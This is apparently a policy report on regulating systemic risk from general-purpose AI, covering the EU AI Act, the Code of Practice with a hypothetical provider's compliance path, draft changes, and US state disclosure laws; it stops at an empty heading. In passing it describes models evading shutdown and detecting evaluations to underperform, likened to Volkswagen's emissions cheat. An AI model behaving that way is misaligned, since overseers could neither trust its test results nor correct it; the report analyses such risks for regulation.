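# Regulating systemic risk from general-purpose AI: standardised risk mitigation and its limits

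## What systemic risk is, and what can be standardised

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks competently, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are the best-known examples. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies develop the most capable ones, often called frontier models. A frontier model available to millions of people might help somebody prepare a biological or cyber attack, or might cause large-scale harm with no malicious person involved. European Union law calls dangers of this size "systemic risk".

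Governments disagree about how to reduce systemic risk. The EU obliges companies to assess and mitigate it, while some US states oblige them to publish how they do so. Other governments rely on voluntary promises and public testing, set their own tests, or regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself. Much of the disagreement is about how far the work can be standardised, that is, turned into steps, tests or limits that apply to every company.

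### A model without a single use

Safety law usually starts from a product and its purpose. A regulator who knows that a device is a car brake can say how quickly it must stop a car. Most of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, follows this pattern. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act's risk levels apply to specific uses. Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers counts as high-risk because of its purpose.

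A general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model may draft letters for a law firm, write code for a bank and answer a chemistry student's questions, and the company that trained it may know little about most of the products that contain it. The Act therefore treats the model separately from the systems built on it. The European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) that an agent can count as a high-risk system because of its use, while the model underneath it falls under different duties.

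Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that this variety defeats fixed design rules and uniform performance tests. They point out that regulation generalises, so it needs a fairly stable class of things that cause known problems for known reasons. Regulators can still put an AI-assisted brake through the ordinary brake test, but they have no equivalent for a model whose uses depend on whatever people ask of it. The argument is strong against any single test of whether a model is "safe", but weaker against a test for one named danger, such as help with making a pathogen. How far standardised tests can work therefore depends largely on which dangers the law names.

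### The legal definition

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Systemic risk is much narrower, and a risk must meet three conditions to qualify:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
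- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

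The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it to research on bank runs, in which one bank's failure brings down others and endangers the whole system. In finance, the risk comes from the links between institutions, whereas the AI Act locates it in the capabilities of individual models, which the three scholars consider a conceptual error. Older and smaller models can also cause harm on a large scale. As an example, the scholars cite image generators far from the frontier that people have used to make sexualised fakes of real women and children.

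Whether a risk counts as systemic depends on how the Act's word "specific" is read. Suppose that an older model and a new one both give an attacker some help. If "risk" means the general category of assisted attacks, that risk is not specific to the new model, and hardly any risk would qualify. Hacker and colleagues conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that a risk is systemic under the Act when the most advanced models raise it significantly above the level that less advanced models already pose. For attacks, this means comparing uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with what they could do without it. Awkwardly, if old and new models help an attacker about equally, the risk is not systemic on this reading, however high it is. The threshold also rises as the best models improve, so a model can leave the class because a competitor has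 released a better one, even though its own dangers have not changed.

They also object to the "Union market" condition because discrimination or environmental damage may barely show in market terms. They would read the phrase broadly, treating fundamental rights as part of the market that EU law constructs. The definition mentions fundamental rights, which supports this reading, although they concede that the wording is not conclusive.

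### The four specified risks

The Act leaves the list of dangers open. A shorter list appears in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code, for short), which independent experts drafted. Providers, meaning the companies that develop models and place them on the market, commit by signing the Code to assess four risks every time:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes the resulting harm much greater.
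- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws automatically and writing the code that exploits them.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

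Signatories must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. These can include discrimination and mass-produced falsehoods, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give them much attention when the four named risks are so prominent. They describe the list as a compromise between negotiators who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and those who wanted to give harms to rights equal weight.

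### Misuse, accidents and models that act against instructions

Large harms can come about in different ways. In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and the model works as that person wants. In an accident, nobody wants the harm and the system fails. Coglianese and Crum describe a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. A model could also act against the instructions of both its developer and its user, for example by evading their attempts to shut it down.

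*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, guidance from Berkeley by Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), lists high-impact misuse, correlated failures of robustness (the same weakness showing up in many places at once) and loss of control as separate sources of severe harm. Coglianese and Crum make a similar distinction by comparing AI to a dog trained to bite, a dog trained badly and a dog that ignores its handler. The dog trained to bite represents AI from a company with bad intentions, whereas most of the worry about weapons concerns the customers of companies that mean no harm.

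The cause determines which protection works. Vetting customers and refusing suspicious requests can stop misuse, but these measures would not have saved the woman in Arizona, and they do not restrain a model that disregards its instructions. The four specified risks are not grouped by cause. The Code's weapons category covers both accidents and attacks, and manipulation can come from a political operator or from the model's own tendencies.

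The European Commission's Code distinguishes a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw, from its propensities, meaning what it is inclined to do, such as deceive people. The Code also has a category called affordances, which covers circumstances such as the tools a model can operate. A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its answers, monitoring accounts or restricting access.

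In misuse, a person supplies the intention, so the model's capability and safeguards matter most. Loss of control also depends on propensity, meaning what the model is inclined to do. Safeguards and propensity overlap, because refusal training works by changing the model's inclinations. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, so counting refusals tests the safeguard and shows very little about capability. For this reason, the Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of "the model" and calls for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full abilities in a test. Risk can also rise while capability stays the same, for instance when somebody finds a way round a filter or the provider connects the model to new tools.

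### Four kinds of rule

Regulators of food, chemicals and cars had to decide what a safety rule should specify long before general-purpose AI existed. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by whether they intervene at the planning, acting or output stage of a company's work.

A prescriptive rule intervenes in the acting stage by specifying what companies must install or do, such as fitting seat belts in cars. Such rules suit industries in which companies work in similar ways and the technology changes slowly. Elsewhere they demand too much of some companies and too little of others, and they remove the incentive to find something better. They can also fail to prevent the harm they address. Coglianese and Crum observe that banning the use of race as a variable will not end discrimination if a model picks up the same pattern from postcodes. They do accept narrow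 prescriptions for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as a limit on exhaust emissions, and lets companies find the cheapest way to meet it. This works only if the result, or something closely tied to it, can be measured reliably. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes a case where measurement failed. Volkswagen's cars passed the official test using software that recognised it, then emitted up to 40 times as much pollution on the road as people had assumed from the legal limits. AI models could defeat tests in a similar way, and the Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. A goal with no measure is weaker still. *From Principles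 to Rules* (2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a regulatory principle, but nobody can check compliance with it until someone decides how safe a system must be and how to test it.

A process standard intervenes at the planning stage and specifies the steps a company must take, but not the result. Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation. Their main example is food safety. American inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and correct any breach. The plants choose the limits, and inspectors review the plans and records and can take their own samples.

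A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information, as food labelling rules do. It suits hazards where buyers, investors or officials can understand the information and act on it. Coglianese and Lazer regard disclosure as a goal in itself when it is meant to inform the public, and as a basic process rule when it is meant to make managers attend to harms they had ignored, though without the duty to plan that would normally follow. They do not treat it as a separate instrument in either case.

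The choice among the other three instruments in their analysis depends on how much it costs government to measure the harm, and on how much companies differ from one another and change over time. A performance standard works when measurement is cheap, and a prescriptive rule works when companies are alike and stable. The theoretical case for a process standard is strongest when neither condition holds, because the company then knows far more about its own risks than the regulator can.

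General-purpose AI fits that last description fairly well, though perhaps not for the usual reason. The Code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, and these companies build broadly similar models. A fixed technical rule is risky mainly because the methods change quickly. The risk is also hard to measure, since regulators cannot count catastrophes that have not happened and must rely on proxies such as capability tests. If those proxies proved accurate, the case for performance standards would be much stronger.

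One weakness of process standards is that a company can plan conscientiously on paper and change nothing. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to draw up reduction plans but does not require them to carry the plans out, and it keeps the plans confidential. Still, Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food-safety rules. Officials can learn whether such planning works by measuring emissions and counting illnesses every year, but nobody has a comparable record for rare catastrophes.

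### Binding in aim, voluntary in method

A rule can require a company to reach a goal but let it choose how. American food rules, for example, require companies to have a plan, but the official guides on how to write one are not binding. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has the same structure. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

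Providers can choose how to meet their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. They may rely on a code of practice until European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that follows that standard is legally presumed to comply, as far as the standard covers the duties. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission that it has adequate means of its own. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page calls the Code an "adequate voluntary tool". A company that declines to sign does not have to take the Code's particular steps, but every duty in Article 55 still applies to it.

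The main instruments were introduced within little more than two years. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies made a non-binding promise to publish safety frameworks, documents that say how a company assesses severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. The AI Act entered into force that August, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Code and the Commission's guidelines on the scope of those duties were published only weeks earlier, on 10 July and 18 July respectively, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

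California enacted a law on frontier models in September 2025, based mainly on disclosure, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The state amended it in 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, providers' duties applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to fine, began on 2 August 2026.

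## The case for binding mitigation, as the European Union requires it

The EU's AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk as well as report on it. A company that accurately disclosed a serious danger and then released the model unchanged might satisfy a law that required only disclosure, but it would break the AI Act.

### Why supporters want a legal duty

The basic argument for binding mitigation is that a company that considers only its own gains and losses will accept more risk than the public would. The company collects the revenue from a powerful model, but if the model helped cause an epidemic or a power grid failure, most of the victims would be people who never bought anything from it. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns, so even a court order to pay compensation would leave much of the cost with the victims. Economists call such a cost to others an externality.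 Pollution is another example, because a factory without pollution rules puts too much waste into a river.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) connects this worry to how companies were behaving when the Commission published the Code. Assessments at the time found that hardly any company had defined how much risk it would accept. The rest could decide just before a release, when they had the most to gain from going ahead. CSET also cites a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. These findings date from mid-2025 and cover only what companies reported, and companies may have done more than that.

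Competition makes the problem worse. Thorough testing can delay a release, and strict filters turn away some legitimate customers, so a careful company loses time and money to a rival that skips both. It may be willing to take these precautions only if its rivals do too. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rule that applies to every company reduces this pressure.

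The rule's effect depends on its reach, since EU law binds only companies that place models on the EU market. CSET expects the effect to spread further, because training these models costs so much that a company is unlikely to build a separate one for each jurisdiction. This argument is persuasive for tests of the model itself but less so for safeguards, since a company can vary its filters and access rules by country far more cheaply than it can train separate models. It can also release a model later in Europe than elsewhere.

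Supporters also want to compare companies. When each company chooses which dangers to test and how to describe the results, an official who reads two reports cannot easily tell whether one model is safer or its developer tested it less thoroughly. Gaps are easier to spot if both companies have to examine the same dangers. Businesses that build on a model also benefit, because most of them could not repeat the developer's tests.

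Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines in her comments on the Code's third draft. She said regulators set safety standards for engines instead of certifying each vehicle built around them. European regulators also approve whole types of vehicle, however. That is closer to the AI Act, which sets duties for models and further duties for high-risk systems built on them. Her main point still holds. A weakness in a widely used model can spread to thousands of products, and the developer is often best placed to fix it.

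Legal certainty matters mostly to the companies. The Act's duties are short and general, so without an agreed method for meeting them, a provider would have to guess what officials would accept and might spend heavily on preparing the wrong things.

The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's Code, its chairs and vice-chairs, support binding rules and helped to design them. In a statement accompanying the Code, they call their own safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. Many civil society groups also want binding rules but think the EU has asked for too little. The European think tank interface (2025) argued for mandatory outside assessment before release, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the third draft had moved away from the Act's commitment to transparency and fundamental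 rights.

Some companies have asked for mandatory rules too. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. CSET reports that OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic voiced support for the Code in July 2025. Their support is weaker evidence that they want binding rules, because a company that must obey the Act anyway may back the Code just as the easiest way to comply.

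### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models, including through documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also mitigate systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether they come from the model's development, release or use. They must report incidents and possible corrective measures to officials without undue delay, and provide cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure.

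The duties begin before release because the article covers risks from development. A model stolen during training could do great harm even if it never legally reaches the market.

None of the four duties sets a numerical threshold. If a provider installs a filter that stops half of all dangerous requests, it has mitigated the risk in the ordinary sense of the word, but Article 55 does not establish whether half is enough. The law therefore requires a company to act but barely specifies how far it must go. The Code is meant to fill that gap without fixing a limit that may soon be out of date.

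### One model's path through the Code

Larch, a hypothetical company, is training a model to write software and help with laboratory research. It expects the model to be among the most capable on the market. Larch has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out its obligations.

Larch begins by writing its safety framework, which must explain how the company will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need at each level of risk, and who inside the company is responsible. Larch must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, though it can give a range of dates. If governments or other outsiders influence whether Larch proceeds, the framework must describe how.

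Larch must confirm the framework through its own approval procedure within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The deadlines and the list of contents are the same for every signatory. The standard of quality is less precise, because the Code requires only that the framework be "state-of-the-art".

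While training continues, Larch runs quick tests, often automated, at points it chooses and justifies, such as after a certain amount of computation or before giving more employees access. Larch must complete a full assessment before release and repeat it when something important changes later.

The full assessment starts with identifying risks. Larch must include the four specified risks, whatever it thinks of them, and look for others, drawing on examples such as major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power. Larch decides which of these others count as systemic, based on its own analysis. Two companies with similar models could therefore list different risks beyond the mandatory four.

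For each risk on its list, Larch then writes scenarios. One might involve a person with basic laboratory training who uses the model to work out why a pathogen will not grow, and another a criminal group that uses it to find flaws in hospital software. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in "appropriate" detail. Writing only one thin scenario per risk would be hard to defend, because signatories also accept that officials will read every measure in light of its purpose.

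Larch then gathers evidence by reading the scientific literature, checking databases of past incidents, interviewing experts and looking at what rival models can already do. It also tests the model. The European Commission's Code requires these evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art" and sets rules on elicitation. Suitable methods include question sets, attacks by skilled testers, and studies of uplift in human participants. Larch must also do some open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions cannot reveal an ability that nobody thought to ask about.

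Suppose the tests find that beginners complete more steps of a harmless laboratory exercise when they have the model. To judge how dangerous the model is, Larch still has to model the risk, which means tracing the path from this result to actual harm. This includes asking how many people would try, whether they could obtain the materials, and which step most of them would still fail. The Code requires up-to-date methods for this work but does not prescribe one.

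Larch must then estimate how probable the harm is and how severe it would be, but it can choose the form. It can give a percentage range and a sum of damage in euros, or a label such as "moderate". This freedom makes sense when the evidence is thin, since a precise figure might be little more than a guess. But it also weakens the comparability that supporters hope for. If Larch files "moderate" and a rival files a probability distribution, officials cannot compare the two without redoing part of the work.

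Larch now compares the result with the risk tiers in its framework, adding a safety margin for error. The company may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, it must take measures such as holding the model back, restricting it, or withdrawing it if it is already on sale. It then adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. Larch filters answers about pathogens, reserves some laboratory functions for vetted customers, and repeats the assessment.

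This looks like a performance standard, which sets a pass mark and leaves the company free to choose its method, except that Larch set the pass mark itself. CSET argues that this still helps, because a company that defines its criteria in advance cannot quietly relax them just before a release. The restraint is looser than that suggests, because Larch may relax a criterion by updating its framework. But it must record what changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office, so the change would not go unnoticed.

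The safeguards must be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to get round them. The Code lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, including cleaning the training data and giving access to the model in stages, but none is compulsory.

The Code's requirements on theft are more definite. Every signatory must plan for an attack by a group roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The group already has substantial equipment for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Signatories must also guard against insiders. Larch may depart from the Code's list of security measures if its alternatives achieve the same objectives, so this part of the Code comes closest to a performance standard that applies equally to all. The requirements lapse if someone has already published a more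 capable model for anyone to download, presumably because stealing Larch's model would then add little danger.

Larch must also divide responsibility within the company. It can do this by adopting an example structure from the Code, in which a board committee oversees the work and the executive who monitors systemic risk does not also run research or products. This is meant to keep the person who wants to release the model from also judging whether it is ready.

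Finally, Larch writes a Model Report and gives it to the AI Office by the day of release. The report must justify the decision to proceed and state what would make that justification invalid. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of what the model did. Larch may send most of this up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers that Larch is acting in good faith and Larch has sent it an interim report with the main justification.

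The AI Office does not have to approve the model before release. During the drafting, companies worried that compulsory outside assessment would become a system of advance permission. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) tried to reassure them in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, pointing out that the Model Report was due only at deployment and that a company could disagree with its outside assessors. Larch therefore decides for itself whether to release the model, and officials examine that decision at release or afterwards.

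Larch must update the report whenever something seriously undermines its justification. For its most capable models it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a better one is due in less than a month, or the model is no more dangerous than one already assessed. Larch has to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny.

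### What "appropriate" means

Apart from the description of the attacker, nearly every number in this procedure is a deadline or a minimum count of documents. No number limits how much help a model may give an attacker or how often a safeguard may fail. The Code uses general terms for those questions, so the definitions of those terms matter a good deal.

A measure is "appropriate" under the European Commission's Code if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is the method that model providers accept as best at the time. The state of the art goes beyond best practice and is the forefront of research, governance and technology. Samwald and colleagues add that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively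 rule out the risk.

The standard rises without anyone having to rewrite the Code, which is a great advantage. If researchers invent a much better way to test for dangerous biological knowledge, Larch cannot justify keeping an old question set by pointing out that the Code mentions question sets. But the companies partly define the standard they must meet. If all of them neglect a problem, best practice will not cover it, and officials will have to rely on outside research to argue that companies should do more.

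The second draft had placed this judgement mainly outside the companies. It defined a state-of-the-art evaluation as one that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. That test would have been awkward to apply, since nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers or polls them about methods. However, the final definition of best practice moved the judgement to among the companies themselves.

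### What a signature proves

In its questions and answers about the Code, last updated in July 2026, the European Commission says that the Code creates no obligations and only helps providers meet those in the Act. Providers that sign get a simpler procedure, in which officials concentrate on whether they are following the Code. This should make officials' demands more predictable and reduce paperwork.

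Signatories to the Code do not get immunity. Samwald and colleagues write in the Code's first objective that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". CSET overstates the benefit of signing by calling it a "presumption of conformity", because the Act attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, and the Code is not one.

The difference would matter in a dispute. If Larch followed a harmonised standard, officials who doubted its compliance would have to overcome the presumption. If Larch followed the Code, it would have good evidence of compliance, but the Commission could still conclude that it had failed to mitigate a risk. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) likewise left a provider responsible for systemic risks even where the draft contained no specific measure for them.

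The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to write the Code, rather than leaving it to standards bodies. The experts worked through more than 1,600 written submissions and the results of 40 workshops. According to the European Commission, the process had over 1,400 participants, including companies, academics, civil society groups and EU governments. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

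The AI Office also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that did not immediately carry out every commitment as acting in good faith and would help them reach full compliance. That period ended when enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* says the alternative to signing may be more burdensome and time-consuming. The argument from legal certainty is therefore sound but modest. A company that signs knows which documents to prepare, when to send them and what officials will look at first, but not whether they will find its safeguards "appropriate", which is probably what worries companies most.

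### What the drafters removed

The second draft of the Code was more precise than the final version. Published on 19 December 2024, it contained key performance indicators (KPIs), measurable targets for checking whether a company has kept a commitment. The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, had none, and the drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version. Other passages also changed, and the table compares the second draft with the final Code.

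| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of evaluations | Target: 80% of those used for the highest risk tier are state of the art | All must be "at least state-of-the-art", with no percentage |
| Repeating results | Target: someone has reproduced half of the evaluations used for the highest tier | Reproducibility is part of the quality standard, with no percentage |
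| Effort spent on elicitation | Target for the highest tiers: 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest non-safety project | No target for hours |
| Tests during training | Set milestones, for example every two- to fourfold increase in effective computation | Points that the company chooses and justifies |
| Review of the safety framework | At least every six months | At least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt it |
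| Protection against theft | Level 3 on a security scale from RAND, an American research organisation | A description of the attacker's staff, time and budget |
| Scale for risk tiers | Where possible, fixed and comparable across companies | Each company defines its own measurable tiers |

The many other targets included having larger companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work and share advice on gathering evidence with ten other organisations. The second draft called all of these "potential" indicators and asked for comments, and the European Commission described them as preliminary examples. The drafters therefore abandoned a proposal rather than a requirement that already applied to companies.

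The third draft barely explains the change. It states that it leaves out the KPIs and has "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, describes the draft as a move from prescriptive rules towards results, giving companies more freedom in how they achieve them.

Providers' objections to the earlier draft may be part of the reason. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register that argues the providers' side, calls the target for engineering hours overly prescriptive. A company that automates some of the attacks on its own model may test more thoroughly in fewer hours, yet look worse against the target. The paper also objects to six-monthly reviews of the framework, arguing that they would take safety staff away from research to produce redundant documents.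 The final Code changes both provisions in providers' favour, though this does not prove that the paper, or lobbying in general, caused the changes.

The drafters had their own reasons to be wary of such targets. In the second draft, they adopted the principle of avoiding unnecessary proxies, meaning measures that stand in for what matters. Hours of work are clearly a proxy for good testing. The drafters also declined there to fix a set of safeguards, because a fixed list might become outdated or even counterproductive. Keeping a quota for engineering hours would have been odd given that reasoning.

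The second draft's targets measured effort and the quality of tests, but none capped the danger a model could pose, so a company could have met every one and still released a very dangerous model. The final Code is stricter in one respect, since it requires all evaluations to be state of the art, not just 80% of them. But a percentage is simple for an official to check. If a company reported that it had reproduced one evaluation in ten, an official using the second draft could have seen at once that it had missed a target. Under the final Code, the official first has to argue about how much reproduction good science requires.

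The change to the risk tiers probably matters more than the loss of the percentages. A common scale would have let officials compare companies' judgements of their models, which is one of the main attractions of a binding rule. The second draft asked for such a scale only "where possible", and nobody had yet developed one. Under the final Code, each company has its own scale, so companies follow the same steps but may reach different results.

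The list of mandatory risks also became shorter. The second draft required every signatory to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, for example when many employers use the same biased model to choose staff. The final Code moved it to the further risks that companies must consider. In a joint letter on the third draft, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society organisations rejected the reasoning that risks can be left off the list because other companies can deal with them in finished products. They argued that the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate every systemic risk, even when others must do so too. They also warned that a short list could mislead providers about what the law requires.

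Hacker and colleagues share this concern about the unlisted risks. The counter-argument is that a developer often cannot see how an employer uses its model, and that the Act already has separate rules for recruitment software. However, those rules apply to each product separately, so they are less suited to a bias that enters thousands of products from the same source.

### Who signed and who refused

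Most leading Western developers signed the Code. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It objected to the rest of the Code and called the copyright rules an overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act.

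Uncertainty about what the Code requires is a weak reason for refusing to sign it. The Code does often rely on the word "appropriate", but a company that does not sign has only Article 55 to go by, which is vaguer still. Refusing may have a different advantage, since it lets a company choose what to put forward instead of giving officials a long list of specific promises to check.

The complaint about scope is more serious. The European Commission answers that the Code neither extends the Act's obligations nor adds new ones, because it only sets out one way to meet them. That is legally correct, but it does not settle whether each measure follows from the Act. The unsigned paper in the lobby register argues, more concretely, that the second draft held model developers responsible for how other companies' products behave, when the Act covers many of those products separately.

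There is a good defence of the Code on that point, because Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model as well as its development, and a developer cannot assess those risks without considering the software and tools that people are likely to connect to the model. Other measures are harder to derive from the article. Larch's Model Report, for instance, must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and mention new training techniques that could change the risks more widely. This information would help officials to anticipate danger, but a sceptic could fairly ask why a developer has to forecast its next model as part of a duty to mitigate the risks of the current one.

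CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour officials will want from companies that, like Meta, choose their own method. If so, Meta will have to match much of the Code in substance without having signed it. That would bring supporters closer to the common standard they want, but it would also give some force to Meta's complaint, because officials would be using a document that the Commission calls voluntary to judge what the law requires.

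## The case for disclosure, as US states require it

California, New York and Illinois require less of developers than the EU does. Their laws make the largest companies publish how they manage catastrophic risk and then follow what they have published. Supporters think the methods for testing models and preventing misuse are too immature for a legislature to prescribe. They want lawmakers to first find out what companies do and which measures work.

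### A veto and an expert report

The approach followed Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of advanced models to send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to switch off the models they controlled.

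Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their cost and size. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected to applying strict standards to large models even when they performed only basic functions. But he did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to regulate without Congress. He wanted rules based on evidence of how capabilities were developing, and described ways of reducing catastrophic risk as still "rapidly evolving".

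Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied in a California State Senate press release that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable" and that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. The blogger thezvi, who also criticised the veto, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's main requirement, contrary to its opponents' description, let developers choose their own safety protocols. A company that spent $100 million on a model would have had to write, publish and follow them. On that reading, SB 1047 was already close to a disclosure law, with liability, a shutdown requirement and a new state oversight board added.

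After the veto, Newsom asked the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts for an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) appeared the following June. It covers transparency, the reporting of harmful events and which developers to regulate, and its chapter on transparency includes outside risk assessment and whistleblower protection. It also discusses how to make policy from evidence "beyond observed harms", which matters for rare catastrophes because a state that waited for the first one would learn too late to prevent it.

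### Why supporters want disclosure first

If a legislature wrote today's tests into a statute, companies might have to keep running them after researchers had found better ones. If developers instead had to publish their approaches, one might rely on filters and another on vetting its customers, and officials could compare how well each worked before requiring either. A badly chosen publication rule would also do less harm, since it mostly produces unread documents, while a badly chosen safeguard can block useful products without making anyone safer.

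AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the law that Newsom signed a year after the veto. In the law's findings, the legislature said that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It therefore wanted mandatory, standardised reporting that would warn the public about the most advanced models without burdening smaller companies.

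Employees can see whether a company follows its published plan, which officials cannot tell from reading it. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees who notice the same danger have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

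SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered. The state's Office of Emergency Services will report on safety incidents, and the attorney general on what whistleblowers have said. Both reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information, and the underlying documents are exempt from public records requests. Officials will therefore learn much more than independent researchers, who may be better placed to judge companies' methods.

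Supporters regard disclosure as a form of regulation, not a way of avoiding it. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that government had responded to those technologies by building safeguards rather than banning them or leaving them alone. The Illinois law goes further than earlier laws by adding an audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from transparency to verification.

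### What the three laws have in common

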